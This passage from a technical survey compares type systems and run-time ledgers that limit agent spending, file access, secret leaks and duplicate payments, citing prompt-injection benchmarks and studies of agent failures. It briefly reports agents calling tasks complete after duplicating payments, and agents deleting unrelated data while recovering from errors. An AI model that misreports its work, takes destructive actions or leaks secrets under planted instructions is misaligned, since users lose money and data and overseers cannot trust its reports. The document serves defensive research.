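Khan offers measurements for a different resource, the money agents spend on calls to commercial models. An agent stuck in a loop can make a great many calls before anyone notices. Khan collected 63 confirmed reports of such overruns from 2023 to 2026, each backed by a public GitHub issue, across 21 projects including LangChain, AutoGen, CrewAI and Claude Code. One user reported about $2,150 of unintended spending, and another spent $235 in four days. Developers often fixed the fault within days of a report, but Khan found no case in which they had caught it before it cost at least one user money.

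The catalogue has 47 further entries that are not confirmed overruns. In 28 of them the maintainers of a project acknowledged that it had no working limit on spending, 14 are requests for such a limit, and five are borderline. Khan sorted all 110 entries by their main cause:

| Main cause | Entries |
|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 |
| Costs that the user could not see properly | 22 |
| Growing input to the model | 13 |
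| Growing storage | 13 |
| No working budget in the framework | 12 |
| Several sub-agents drawing on one budget | 11 |
| Settings that the software silently ignored | 6 |
| Images and other media | 6 |

The catalogue shows that overruns keep happening in independent projects, but not how common they are, because Khan went looking for failures. The sorting by cause is also rough. A second person who classified the entries agreed well with Khan on whether each was a confirmed incident, a gap or a request (a kappa of 0.84, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but only moderately on its cause (0.44).

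### A budget that a program cannot copy

Khan's remedy is a Rust library with an affine type called `Budget`. A permit allows one operation, whereas a budget holds an amount that the program can spend in parts. To make this possible with values that a program can use only once, every operation consumes the old budget and returns new ones:

| Operation | Consumes | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| `spend` | one budget | the remaining budget and a receipt, or a refusal |
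| `split` | one budget | two budgets with the same total |
| `merge` | two budgets | one budget with their sum |

Suppose an agent has a budget of 100 units and delegates part of its work to a sub-agent, which may use at most 30. `split` consumes the budget of 100 and returns budgets of 70 and 30. The original budget no longer exists, so no part of the program can spend from it by mistake. The program moves the budget of 30 into the sub-agent's task, and the rest of the program can't use it afterwards. If the sub-agent finishes with 12 units left, it returns them, and `merge` combines 70 and 12 into 82.

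Before each call to the model, `spend` reserves a conservative estimate of the cost. If the estimate exceeds the remaining budget, the library rejects the call without sending a request. After a successful call, the program can use the receipt to reclaim the difference between the estimate and the actual cost. With the default method, estimates are four to six times the actual cost, so much of the budget is unavailable while a call is in progress.

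Khan tested the type with nine short programs that each break one rule. Some reuse a budget after spending, splitting or moving it. Others copy a budget, consume a borrowed one, or call the private constructor. The compiler rejected all nine with the expected errors. The tests rule out a slip in the library itself, such as a `Clone` implementation that someone added for convenience. They can't establish that every faulty program fails to compile, and for that the library relies on the soundness of Rust's type system.

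### Three sub-agents and one budget

The main experiment concerns the forgotten lock. Three sub-agents run at the same time and share a budget of 60 units, where a unit is a thousandth of a cent. Khan estimates that each model call will cost 31 units, but the actual cost is 23. In the faulty version, written in Python, each sub-agent checks that its estimate fits the budget, calls the model, and records the cost when the reply arrives. While the first sub-agent waits for its reply, the other two check the budget and still find 60 units unspent. All three calls go ahead and cost 69 units in total.

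This is a race, a fault that depends on the order in which parts of a program happen to run. The usual remedy is to put a lock around the budget and reserve the estimate before the call, so that the second sub-agent sees only 29 units left. Khan compared the faulty version with locked versions in Python and Rust and with a Rust version that splits an affine budget into three, in 30 runs each:

| Version | Budget | Sub-agents that ran | Units spent | Runs over budget |
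|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, no lock | 60 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Python, lock | 60 | 1 of 3 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, lock | 60 | 1 of 3 | 1 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, affine budget split in three | 60 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, affine budget split in three | 100 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

(The locked Rust version spent less because Khan ran it with a much shorter prompt.)

The three disciplined versions all stayed within the budget, so a correct lock protects the money as well as an affine type does. They differ when the programmer makes a mistake. Khan translated the race into Rust in three ways, none of which compiled: giving the same budget to two sub-agents, cloning it, and spending from the original after a split. A Python program with the lock left out runs and overspends, and it may look correct on a quick reading. Khan's Python port of the library can catch such a mistake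 only at run time.

The 30 runs are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because Khan set the model to give nearly the same output each time, so they amount to one demonstration repeated 30 times. The race is also harmless when the budget is large enough. In further tests, the unlocked version overspent only when the budget was less than three times the actual cost. None of a separate set of 160 runs with more varied output went over the limit, which is better evidence that the library enforces it.

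The affine version splits the budget in advance, which is safe but can leave shares too small to use, as the fourth row of the table shows. A third of 60 units is 20, which is less than the estimate of 31, so the library refused all three calls. The locked versions let one sub-agent finish.

With a single agent there is no race to prevent, and Khan claims no advantage for affine types in that case. A four-line Python counter with the same cost estimates stayed within the budget in all 30 runs, as did the Rust library. Khan also connected the library to Rig, an existing Rust framework for agents, with about 40 lines of code. Four sub-agents running at once under a $0.05 limit spent $0.04. This shows the library can work inside a real framework, though the test covered only one framework, one provider and one kind of task.

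Khan deliberately wrote the faulty programs in these tests, using mistakes that a developer building an agent would make. In an agent program, the model would have to include the lock. The compiler's result would be the same, but the experiment doesn't show how often a model would write the race.

### Whether a program may drop what it has not used

Khan chose an affine type over a linear one. With a linear type, the program would have to use up or hand back every budget on every path. The programmer would have to write code to dispose of a function's budget wherever an unrelated error could stop the function early. An agent that finished its task under budget would have to account for the money left over. None of this would make the limit safer, because a program that drops a budget can only spend less. The choice is also practical, because Rust offers affine types and not linear ones.

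The drawback is that the rest of the program loses any money that is dropped. If the sub-agent in the earlier example stops with an error and drops its last 12 units, the main agent never gets them back. With a linear type, the compiler would have rejected the program unless it returned those units.

AeonBox needs the stricter rule because the session records whether the program has read private data, and the next agent program has to start from that record. If an agent program silently dropped a tainted session, the harness would lose the record. Fonseca therefore requires the program either to end with a session that the harness can keep or to close the session explicitly. A payment permit is more like Khan's budget, since nobody needs an unused permit back and the supplier's money stays where it is.

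### What types alone cannot limit

Some proposals promise more than this. Roberg's *Linear Types for Agent Safety* proposes a design in which an agent with the resource `Budget(5000)` "mathematically cannot" use more than 5,000 units of computation, because the type system would reject any program that did. The Delegation Risk Framework's *Linear Logic for Delegation Risk Budgets* similarly claims that the compiler would keep programs from exceeding their risk budgets.

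Roberg's design has four levels of trust. A small core written by people handles the real files, connections and keys under strict linear types. Agents that people have reviewed may copy a resource, but the system logs every copy. Code straight from a model is held to strict linear types and can use only a limited set of functions. For code in languages without such types, the harness counts uses at run time and stops any agent that reuses a spent token. Roberg also wants each access token for an online service to work for only one call. This part is sound, because such a token is a permit and a type checker can count its uses.

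Khan's library, however, enforces the spending limit at run time. Its `spend` operation subtracts the estimated cost from the remaining budget and refuses if there isn't enough. The type system ensures that no program can bypass this subtraction, for instance by copying the budget first. It can't do the subtraction in advance, because the cost of a call depends on the provider's prices and the length of a reply the model hasn't written yet. Khan contrasts this with blockchains such as Ethereum, where the price of each instruction is part of the system and software can calculate costs beforehand.

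Even the run-time limit holds only if the estimates are high enough and the provider reports usage correctly. Khan simulated a provider that reported half of the true cost, and 666 of 1,000 sessions went over the limit. When the provider reported a fifth of it, all 1,000 did. The library could not detect the problem because it receives only the reported figures.

A type system can limit the number of calls. A harness can issue five permits, and in bounded linear logic (1992), a type can allow up to n uses of a value. But a call limit is a poor substitute for a spending limit. Khan tested three agent frameworks that cap steps or turns, and with the more verbose models they exceeded the spending limit by up to 1,395 percent.

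The Rust interface for the running example has the same weakness. A `PayPermit` allows one payment, but the agent program chooses the amount, so it could send the supplier $50,000 with a single permit. The harness can prevent this by storing the supplier and the maximum amount in the permit's private fields when it creates the permit. `pay` then checks the request against those fields before sending any money. This check happens at run time, as in Khan's library, while the type system prevents the program from changing the fields or reusing the permit.

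## The case for typing what an agent may touch rather than how often

A permit limits how many payments a program can make, but an attacker needs only one payment to steal the money and one message to obtain a password. The main alternative to counting uses is to restrict what a program can reach and where it can send data. According to Odersky and colleagues, instructions planted by an attacker can do real harm only by moving private data to an unauthorized destination or by triggering an action outside the agent's permissions. They would rather make the language safe than rely on a trustworthy model, so they treat the model as a possible attacker.

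The main example is an agent that compares confidential contracts. The agent has to read the contracts and send text to the company that hosts the model, so a sandbox must allow both. A leak happens when the text it sends comes from the contracts. Permits would not help, because a program can leak a contract by reading it once and sending it once. A type checker has to track which code can affect the outside world and keep the contracts away from that code to stop the leak.

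### Capture sets

TACIT does this with capture checking, an experimental feature of Scala 3. Capture checking adds a capture set to each type, listing the capabilities, such as file handles, that a value of that type might use. Suppose `f` is a file. This function writes a piece of text to it:

```
(s: String) => f.write(s)
```

Its type is `String ->{f} Unit`, and the compiler infers the `{f}` from the code. A function with an empty capture set is pure, so it can compute a result but can't write to a file, send a message or change anything else outside itself.

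To use files, a program names a directory and supplies a block of code:

```
requestFileSystem("/work"): fs =>
  fs.access("report.tmp").read()
```

The library creates the capability `fs`, passes it to the block and invalidates it when the block ends. A program might try to keep its access by returning a function that reads a file later:

```
val later = requestFileSystem("/work"): fs =>
  () => fs.access("secret.txt").read()
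```

The returned function uses `fs`, so its capture set contains `fs`. But `fs` exists only inside the block, so the type of the block's result can't include it, and the compiler rejects the program. Network access and external commands work the same way, with a list of permitted hosts or commands in place of the directory.

Confidential data arrives in a wrapper called `Classified`. A program can't take the data out, but it can transform the data inside the wrapper with `map`:

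```
trait Classified[T]:
  def map[U](op: T -> U): Classified[U]
```

The plain arrow in `T -> U` means `map` accepts only pure functions. A program can use `map` to compute the length of a secret key, and the result is also classified, but it can't use `map` to write the key to a file, because that function wouldn't be pure. When a program prints a classified value, the model receives only asterisks, while the user sees the content on a separate channel. To summarize a contract, the program sends it to a second model that the user trusts, and the summary comes back classified.

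All this fails if a program can use a capability without the compiler tracking it. *Safe Mode*, a page of Scala's official documentation, lists the features agent programs can't use: type casts that the compiler can't check, annotations that switch off checks, and reflection, which lets a program look up code by name as it runs. Programs may call only library modules that are compiled in safe mode or that a programmer has marked `@assumeSafe`. The compiler doesn't check whether modules marked this way are safe, so someone has to verify them by other means. When VirtusLab's *Safe Scala* described safe mode in 2026, only nightly builds of the compiler included it.

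### How well TACIT keeps secrets

Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT on a software project with a folder of secrets, such as access keys and confidential documents. They combined 12 ordinary tasks with 10 sets of planted instructions, and added 11 malicious requests in which the user asked for secrets outright or pretended to have the authority to see them. They ran these 131 trials with the secrets in `Classified` and again with the secrets as plain text. The table shows the share of trials in which no secret appeared in the agent's output:

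| Model | Trials | `Classified` | Plain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 120 with planted instructions | 100% | 100% |
| | 11 malicious requests | 100% | 81.8% |
| | All 131 | 100% | 98.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 120 with planted instructions | 100% | 97.5% |
| | 11 malicious requests | 100% | 27.3% |
| | All 131 | 100% | 91.6% |

With the types, neither model leaked anything. Without them, most of the leaks came from the 11 malicious requests. MiniMax leaked secrets in response to eight of them and Claude in response to two. The planted instructions succeeded in only three of 240 trials with plain text, so the types had few leaks to prevent in that part of the test.

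The agents could still do useful work with the secrets, such as summarizing a confidential incident report. Both models completed more of the ordinary tasks with `Classified` than without it. MiniMax improved slightly, to 90.0 percent, and Claude considerably, to 99.2 percent. Odersky and colleagues think Claude's gain may be an artifact, because without the types Claude often ran out of time or stopped to warn the user about an attack.

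TACIT was also tested on AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection. Across two models and four kinds of work, one of 1,926 attacks counted as successful under the benchmark's scoring. In that trial, the agent did what the user wanted but quoted the attacker's text in its answer, which the policy allowed. On general benchmarks, models did about as well writing typed Scala as making ordinary tool calls.

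### Effect types and hidden constructors

ELBA, the Haskell system, controls a program mainly through the program's overall type. Most agents need some effects, though a calculator agent can work without any. Zhou and colleagues' main example is an agent that compiles bibliographies and may write only entries from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. They define an effect type, `BibIO`, with three operations: searching the database, fetching an entry and appending an entry to a file. Haskell's general function for writing files has a different effect type, `IO`, so a program of type `BibIO` can't call it.

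The model could still invent an entry and append it. To prevent this, the fetching function returns a value of type `Trusted Bib`, and the appending function accepts only that type. Like `PayPermit`, `Trusted` has a hidden constructor, so a program can obtain one only by fetching it. Unlike a permit, a trusted entry is reusable. In a test with 100 tasks, all 925 citations from the ELBA agent were correct. An ordinary tool-calling agent with the same model got the authors, year or identifier wrong in 19 of 1,002 citations.

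ELBA represents file capabilities as values of type `Path`. The harness grants the program a path to one directory, `root`, which the program can narrow to a file with `root // "report.tmp"`. The function for reading files requires a `Path`, so a program that passes it the text `"/etc/passwd"` doesn't type-check. A program that uses `//` to climb out of the directory does type-check, but `//` follows any links and rejects the path at run time.

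When a `BibIO` program calls the model to generate another program, Haskell infers that the new program must also have type `BibIO`, so a sub-agent is bound by its parent's policy. The parent can impose a stricter policy, for instance by requesting a program with no effects, but it can't relax the policy. Zhou and colleagues prove that any guarantee the language makes for all well-typed programs still holds when a model writes parts of a program during the run, as long as each part type-checks. The proof covers any such guarantee, so it should extend to single use in a language with linear types.

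### What ELBA's policies cost

ELBA controls where data goes with an existing Haskell library called LIO, which labels data by its source and by who may see it. The program carries a label too. When it reads a page from an untrusted website, its label changes, and it can no longer write to places that require trusted data. The types prevent a program from avoiding the labels, but LIO compares them at run time, so a violation stops the program partway through.

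Zhou and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo's tasks for the workplace chat service Slack, with 21 user tasks and five attacks that make 105 combinations. All four models resisted every attack, even without the policies. Since attackers may find more persuasive instructions, Zhou and colleagues then simulated the worst case by forcing any sub-agent that read planted instructions to carry them out. They ran the 105 combinations seven times with each model, for a total of 735 trials:

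| Model | Attacks resisted, with policies | Attacks resisted, without | Tasks completed, with policies | Tasks completed, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 735 | 425 | 351 | 523 |
| Opus 4.8 | 735 | 460 | 312 | 557 |
| GPT 5.4 | 735 | 621 | 338 | 558 |
| Sonnet 5 | 735 | 540 | 294 | 494 |

The perfect score rests on a manual correction. The benchmark counted 29 of the 2,940 protected trials as successful attacks, but Zhou and colleagues reviewed them all by hand and found no violation.

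The policies reduced the number of completed tasks by 33 to 44 percent. Because they also block legitimate behavior, the models completed fewer tasks even when there were no attacks, finishing 8 to 10 of the 21 tasks with the policies and 14 to 18 without them. VirtusLab expects a similar trade-off for safe Scala, since an agent becomes less useful as more of its data is off limits.

ELBA still did better than CaMeL, an earlier defense in which the model has to write its program before it sees any data. With policies on and no attacks, CaMeL completed four to six of the 21 tasks. ELBA took about three times as long, mainly because it calls the model more often. Type errors were a minor problem. Runs averaged 0.13 retries, and the model failed to produce a valid program within the retry limit in only seven of 2,688 runs.

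### Accepting or rejecting each action as a whole

*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) builds on TACIT's approach but lets the model's code shape the agent itself. A developer writes `agent[T](task)` wherever the program needs a result, where `task` describes the work in plain language and `T` is the type of the result. When the program reaches that point, the model writes code for the task, and the compiler checks it as if the developer had typed it there. The code can use only the variables, functions and capabilities available at that point, so these serve as its permissions.

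In one example, the program has a balance of 100 and asks the model to subtract 50 and return the new balance as an integer. The model writes:

```
balance -= 50
s"remaining: $balance"
```

The second line returns text instead of an integer. The compiler rejects both lines, so the balance stays at 100. Python would have run the subtraction before the mistake became apparent, and a corrected second attempt would have subtracted another 50.

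An accepted program can still stop halfway. If it deletes `report.tmp` and the payment then times out, the file stays deleted. The program may also contain further `agent` calls, and the compiler checks the code for each call only when the program reaches it, after the earlier lines have run.

With DeepSeek V4 Flash, the compiler rejected 8.6 percent of the code on a benchmark of hard research questions and 22.4 percent on customer service tasks for a retailer. The model solved 76.0 percent of 392 customer service tasks with LACUNA. Zhao and colleagues call this on par with an ordinary tool-calling agent, but they report that the ordinary agent solved 90.0 percent with the same model.

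### The second deletion and the second payment

Suppose the harness lets an agent work in the folder that contains `report.tmp`. TACIT accepts this program:

```
requestFileSystem("/work"): fs =>
  val f = fs.access("report.tmp")
  f.delete()
  f.delete()
```

After the first `delete`, `f` has the same type as before, so the second call also type-checks. The capture set doesn't help, because a block that uses `fs` once has the same capture set as one that uses it ten times. Effect types have the same limitation. In ELBA, a program that appends one entry has the same type, `BibIO`, as a program that appends two.

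Payments are no different. For AgentDojo's banking tasks, TACIT provides this function:

```
def sendMoney(recipient: String, amount: Double,
    subject: String, date: String): MessageResult
```

TACIT protects these payments from planted instructions. Past transactions arrive as `Classified` values, so the model that writes the program never reads text an attacker has hidden in them. But the type of `sendMoney` allows a second call, so the retry program would pass the type checker.

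Odersky and colleagues wouldn't regard this as a hole in TACIT, because its guarantees exclude logical errors by the model. The second payment goes to the right supplier, whom the user has authorized the agent to pay. Their claim that harm takes only two forms is about attacks, but the retry program can pay twice without an attacker if the connection is slow. They suggest adding run-time checks such as rate limits to TACIT's library, but leave this to future work.

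### Making a capability expire

The type checker could forbid the second `delete` only if the first made `f` and every other name for the same file handle unusable. The program must also have no way of getting a new handle, but in TACIT it can call `access` again.

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Typestate via Revocable Capabilities*, extended the Scala 3 compiler so that a function can revoke a capability. The function's type names the argument that becomes unusable:

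```
def close(f: OpenFile^): ClosedFile^ @kill(f)
```

After `close(f)`, the compiler rejects any use of `f`. If `c` might refer to either file `a` or file `b`, closing `a` also makes `c` unusable, but `b` remains available. Functions without the annotation can use a file repeatedly, whereas in a linear type system every function that uses a linear value has to consume it. Allowing repeated use would suit `report.tmp`, which a program may need to read several times before deleting. Jia and colleagues demonstrated their prototype on files, locks and communication protocols, but not on agent programs.

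The official Scala compiler has a similar feature, called separation checking. Scala's *Separation Checking*, another page of the documentation, explains that once a program has passed a value to a `consume` parameter, it may not use that value again. A harness could define a payment permit this way:

```
class PayPermit extends ExclusiveCapability

def pay(consume p: PayPermit^, to: Account, amount: Int): Boolean
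```

The checker should reject the retry program and accept the branching program if `delete` has a similar permit. It also rejects programs that consume a value in a loop, according to Scala's *SepCheck*, a summary of the checker's rules. The permit is affine because a program may leave `p` unused, although the documentation calls this kind of access linear.

Scala can therefore already limit a permit to one use, but TACIT's library doesn't do this, and adding it would take more than a change of settings. Separation checking requires its own experimental option, which the documentation describes as less mature than capture checking and which the requirements for safe mode don't mention. Separation checking also exempts shared capabilities, and TACIT declares its capabilities for files, networks and external commands as shared. Scala's *Stateful Capabilities* classes all other capabilities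 as exclusive, so a permit has to be a new, exclusive type that only the harness can create.

Making a permit exclusive doesn't limit it to one use. Scala defines an *ExclusiveCapability* as one that only one process should use at a time, and that process may use it repeatedly. The limit comes from `consume`, and a small mistake in the library could remove it. For types that Scala classes as mutable, `^` after the type means full access and leaving it out means read-only access, which a program may consume any number of times. If a developer made `PayPermit` mutable and left out the `^` in the definition of `pay`, a program could pay twice with the same permit, as it could in Rust if `pay` only borrowed the permit.

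## The case for counting uses while the agent runs

A type checker examines one program at a time, so it can miss a payment that an agent repeats across programs. Suppose the model submits a program with a single call to `pay`. The program passes the check and sends the payment request, but no answer arrives in time, so it ends with an error. The model reads the error and writes a new program, again with a single call to `pay`. If the harness mints a new permit for it, the new program also passes, and the supplier may be paid twice, for a total of $1,000. The harness is at fault because it minted two permits for one decision by the user, even though neither program used a permit twice.

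To avoid this, the harness has to record which of the user's decisions it has already acted on. The agent program can't keep that record because its variables disappear when it ends. The harness's own memory isn't enough if the harness can crash or several copies of it run at once. Supporters of run-time counting therefore keep the count in a ledger outside the agent program and every copy of the harness, and send every payment through it.

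### Rewrites and restarts

Agents that write programs often repeat calls they have already made. An ordinary bug can cause this, even when no message is lost. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, studied recorded runs from AppWorld, a simulated set of apps in which agents act by writing Python. In 13,988 runs, they found 1,897 pieces of code that had failed after at least one call that changes data. In 70.6 percent of these cases, the agent rewrote the code and made the same calls again. For example, if line 1 adds a product to a shopping cart and line 3 fails, the agent receives an error about line 3 and may run line 1 again when it runs the corrected code. Static type checking would prevent some of these failures by catching the bug before line 1 runs, but it would not prevent failures caused by a server's response.

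Many repeated calls are harmless. To find out how many cause harm, Trofimov and Novikov replayed 200 of the failures and compared the apps' databases before and after. They estimate that 24.6 percent of the recoveries left lasting harm when the failed code had changed something. Of the 30 harmful recoveries in the sample, 20 repeated an effect, four deleted data unrelated to the task, and six made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. The rate may not carry over to current agents. One small open model produced more than half of the confirmed cases, older models produced most of the others, and nearly all of them involved a single shopping app.

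Restarts cause the same problem more directly. Many frameworks let a user rewind an agent to an earlier point, and some do it automatically after a crash. Rewinding restores the agent's memory but not the outside world, so a permit that the agent has already used can reappear. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this with simulated services. The agent repeated a completed transaction in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 without one. A used single-use approval worked again in both attempts when the server checked only its signature, but never when the server recorded which approvals had been used. The tests are small and use one model, but Zheng and colleagues also surveyed 12 major agent frameworks and found none that ensures a tool call takes effect exactly once.

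Linear types can't prevent an agent from repeating a single-use operation after it is restored from a saved state. Their guarantee covers one run of a program from start to finish, and a restore starts the run again from the middle.

### One confirmation, two tokens

Xu and colleagues call the general problem semantic replay. In their example, a user confirms one $500 transfer. The server that issues authorizations creates a single-use token, z₁, and the transfer succeeds, but the acknowledgement never reaches the agent, so the agent requests the same transfer again. The server would reject z₁ as spent, but because this is a new request, it issues a new single-use token, z₂, and another $500 goes out. Each token worked only once, as intended, but two transfers went through when the user had confirmed only one.

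An authorization's budget is the number of times the user has agreed to the action, and semantic replay means exceeding that budget. It can occur even if each token can be used only once. Permits have the same weakness because a permit, like a token, is only one representation of what the user decided.

Across all the uncertain outcomes that Xu and colleagues tested, the agent proposed an equivalent call again in 4,036 of 10,152 runs, or 39.8 percent:

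| Uncertain outcome | Runs with an equivalent new call |
|---|---|
| Lost acknowledgement | 58.0% |
| Timeout | 46.0% |
| Ambiguous result | 31.0% |
| Delegation or restart | 24.0% |

The rate varied little between model families, from 36 to 44 percent. A server that tracked only spent tokens issued a new one every time.

These figures count proposals, and a careful model would check the account before paying again. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) told models to perform every action exactly once and counted actual duplicates in 25,930 runs against six simulated services. After a lost acknowledgement, the six strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5 percent of runs, because they first looked up whether it had gone through. But when the original request was still on its way, they duplicated it in 56 percent of runs. When the network delivered a request twice, the action happened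 twice in 74 percent of runs. In 90 percent of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as complete.

A better model couldn't solve the slow-request problem by looking things up. Li proves this by comparing a request that has vanished with one that takes effect only after the agent has stopped waiting. Until the slow request takes effect, the agent observes the same things in both cases. An agent that pays again when a request has vanished will therefore also pay again when it is slow, and the supplier will receive both payments.

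### Issued, prepared, committed

CapLease, the system that Xu and colleagues propose, ties the count to the user's confirmation instead of to a token. For each confirmation, the ledger stores a record with the exact action (the user, the operation, all its arguments and its target), an identifier for the confirmation, and the budget, which is normally 1. The ledger accepts only one record for each combination of action and confirmation, so an agent that asks again after a lost acknowledgement gets the existing record and no new budget. A sub-agent or a restarted agent also gets no new budget, since neither changes what the user confirmed.

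Each use in the budget goes through three states:

1. **Issued:** the user has confirmed the payment, but nothing has happened yet. It is still possible to revoke the authorization.
2. **Prepared:** the ledger has admitted the payment and created an idempotency key for it. The change from issued to prepared is a single indivisible step, so if two sub-agents try to pay at the same moment, only one succeeds.
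3. **Committed:** a receipt with the same key has come back from the receiver.

The ledger marks the payment as prepared before the request is sent. If the ledger were updated only after the receipt arrived, a crash in between could leave the authorization unused even though the payment had gone through, and the agent would pay again. But recording the payment first means that, after a crash, the ledger may contain a prepared payment without showing whether the request was sent.

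The idempotency key resolves this by letting the harness send the request again with the same key, so the supplier gets $500 once, whether or not the first request arrived. If the receiver ignores keys, sending the request again may pay the supplier twice, and giving up may leave the supplier unpaid.

Xu and colleagues express the guarantee as a chain of inequalities:

```
real effects  ≤  admitted uses  ≤  issued uses  ≤  budget
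```

The ledger by itself keeps the number of admitted uses within the budget. Keeping the number of real effects within the number of admitted uses also requires a receiver that acts on each key at most once. In 12,000 tests, Xu and colleagues killed and restarted the process at twelve different points. No spent authorization became usable again, and effects were duplicated only when the receiver ignored the key. The ledger's steps took 0.92 milliseconds in total on average, far less time than a model needs to write a program.

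CapLease also gives the agent's side a signed copy of the record. Xu and colleagues compared this design with a plain ledger kept only on the server, and the two protected equally well. The protection comes from the durable record, so the agent could just as well hold a typed permit instead of the signed copy.

The ledger still has to detect when two calls are equivalent. In a test with 324 pairs of equivalent calls, rules written for each tool reduced the share of missed pairs from 13.9 to 0.9 percent. The rules produced no false matches in another 324 pairs whose calls had different effects.

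Some other run-time limits don't reliably stop an agent from repeating an action the user approved once. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a gateway that gives each approved request a signed token. In its sample policy for a bank, the token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and allows one call. An agent can delegate part of its budget to another agent but can't increase it. However, none of the seven conditions for issuing a token requires that no earlier token has been used for the same user decision, so a repeated request may get a new one. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) instead limits the total number of irreversible actions in a session, and each sub-agent inherits its parent's count. A limit of one would stop a second payment, but a limit of ten would let the agent pay the same supplier ten times.

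### Who should choose the idempotency key

A key works only if the retry carries the same key as the original request. The simplest arrangement is to let the model choose it. When Li changed the simulated services so that all of them accepted keys, models attached one in 98 percent of runs, and the overall rate of duplicates fell from 28 to 4 percent. Retries of slow requests show where the remaining duplicates came from:

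| How the agent retried | Retries | Duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| With the original key | 432 | 0% |
| After a first attempt without a key | 56 | 68% |
| With a changed key | 2 | 100% |

Trofimov and Novikov had less success when the model supplied the keys. They had a small open model continue from 17 failed pieces of code and label every operation with a key. This didn't detectably reduce harm, because the model gave the same operation a new key when it rewrote the code. The model was weaker than most of Li's, and its task was probably harder too, since it had to recognize an old operation inside a new program, while Li's agents repeated a single call they had just made.

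The harness could instead compute the key from the content of the call. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) combines the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and a time window. Two intended $500 payments would then count as one if they fell in the same window, while a retry in the next window, or by a different agent, would count as new. Trofimov and Novikov checked a similar scheme, without the time window, against their recorded runs. It would have caught every harmful call in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries. But in 30 runs it would also have matched calls that the task required, such as putting a product back into a cart that the agent had just emptied.

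CapLease avoids both problems by computing the key from the ledger's record. A rewritten program gets the same key because it acts on the same confirmation, and a second $500 payment that the user confirms separately gets a different key.

Attaching keys to requests works better than waiting. Li tested requests that took between 40 seconds and two hours to go through. A harness that waited up to an hour before checking achieved exactly one effect in 84 percent of runs and took about 50 minutes of simulated time per run. A harness that attached keys achieved exactly one effect in 94 percent of runs and took a minute and a half per run.

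Not every risky operation needs a key. In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) point out that whether an action is safe to repeat is separate from whether it can be undone. Canceling an order is irreversible but safe to repeat, while adding an item to a cart is easy to correct but unsafe to repeat. The harness needs this information for each tool, along with whether the receiver honors keys, but tools seldom supply enough of it. In an earlier paper, *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) examined the labels on 98,291 tools and noted that shared tool interfaces usually don't even show whether an effect occurred.

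### When a wider permission blocks a program

Counting gets harder when one permission covers several actions. *Agenra* addresses this problem with a policy language and a monitor that checks every call an agent makes. The core of the monitor is written in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, and comes with proofs about its behavior. The proofs don't cover the Python code that translates policies and runs the tools, so the developer has to trust that code.

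Suppose a task may delete `report.tmp` once and `draft.tmp` once. The policy lists two permissions:

1. Delete `draft.tmp`, once.
2. Delete `report.tmp`, once.

For each call, the monitor goes down the list and charges the first permission that fits and still has uses left. Now a developer widens permission 1 to cover either file. This seems harmless, because any deletion that fitted a permission before still fits one. But the results change for whole sequences:

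| Deletions, in order | Original policy | Wider policy |
|---|---|---|
| `draft.tmp`, `report.tmp` | both succeed | both succeed |
| `report.tmp`, `draft.tmp` | both succeed | the second fails |
| `report.tmp`, `report.tmp` | the second fails | both succeed |

Under the wider policy, deleting `report.tmp` uses up permission 1, which comes first in the list. Only permission 2 is left, and it doesn't cover `draft.tmp`, so a legitimate program fails. A program can also delete `report.tmp` twice by using both permissions, which would destroy any new file that had appeared under that name.

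The monitor can't always choose the right permission to use up without predicting what the agent will do next. Suppose one single-use permission covers deleting file A or B, another covers A or C, and the agent deletes A. Using up the first permission would prevent the monitor from allowing a later deletion of B, and using up the second would prevent it from allowing a later deletion of C.

Agenra therefore checks changes to a policy before they take effect. It looks for a matching between the old policy's counters and the new policy's. Whenever the old policy can charge for a call, the new one must be able to as well, and the counters must still match afterwards. If such a matching exists, every sequence of calls that worked before will still work, however long it is. Raising a limit always passes this test, as does adding a permission at the end of the list or swapping two neighboring permissions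 that never cover the same action. For other changes, Python code proposes a matching and Lean checks it.

The researchers tested the method on 51 policy changes. It certified all 21 that preserved every legitimate sequence and none of the 30 that broke at least one. Because the researchers wrote the changes themselves, the results don't show how often real changes break legitimate sequences. The method also certified one change from a real project, an app builder that raised its free quota from five messages to ten.

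A certified change can still be unsafe. If a developer raises the limit on sending a report from one to two, every old program still works, but the agent can now send the report twice. Agenra checks separately whether the agent should be able to do that.

Agenra also has an equivalent of permits. A reviewer can approve one exact call, and the monitor consumes the approval before the tool runs. Within a task, each approval allows at most one call. If the tool fails, the approval and the quota are used up, even if the call had no effect. This method requires no support from the receiver, but the agent can't use the same approval to finish an interrupted payment, which it could do with CapLease and a key.

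### From song licenses to consumable credentials

Twenty years earlier, music players also had to choose which permission to use up. *Applying Algebraic Specifications on Digital Right Management Systems* (2011) gives a simple example. One license lets the user play song A or song B once, and another lets the user play song A or song D ten times. If the player counts the first play of song A against the one-time license, the user can no longer play song B.

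Barth and Mitchell (2006), in *Managing Digital Rights using Linear Logic*, proved that every method that chooses a license as each song plays has a flaw of this kind, because it allows some sequence of plays under one license but refuses it under a more flexible one. One of their solutions lets the player revise its earlier choices, using linear logic to keep its records consistent. In the file example, this would allow the program that deletes `report.tmp` and then `draft.tmp`, but it would still let a program delete `report.tmp` twice.

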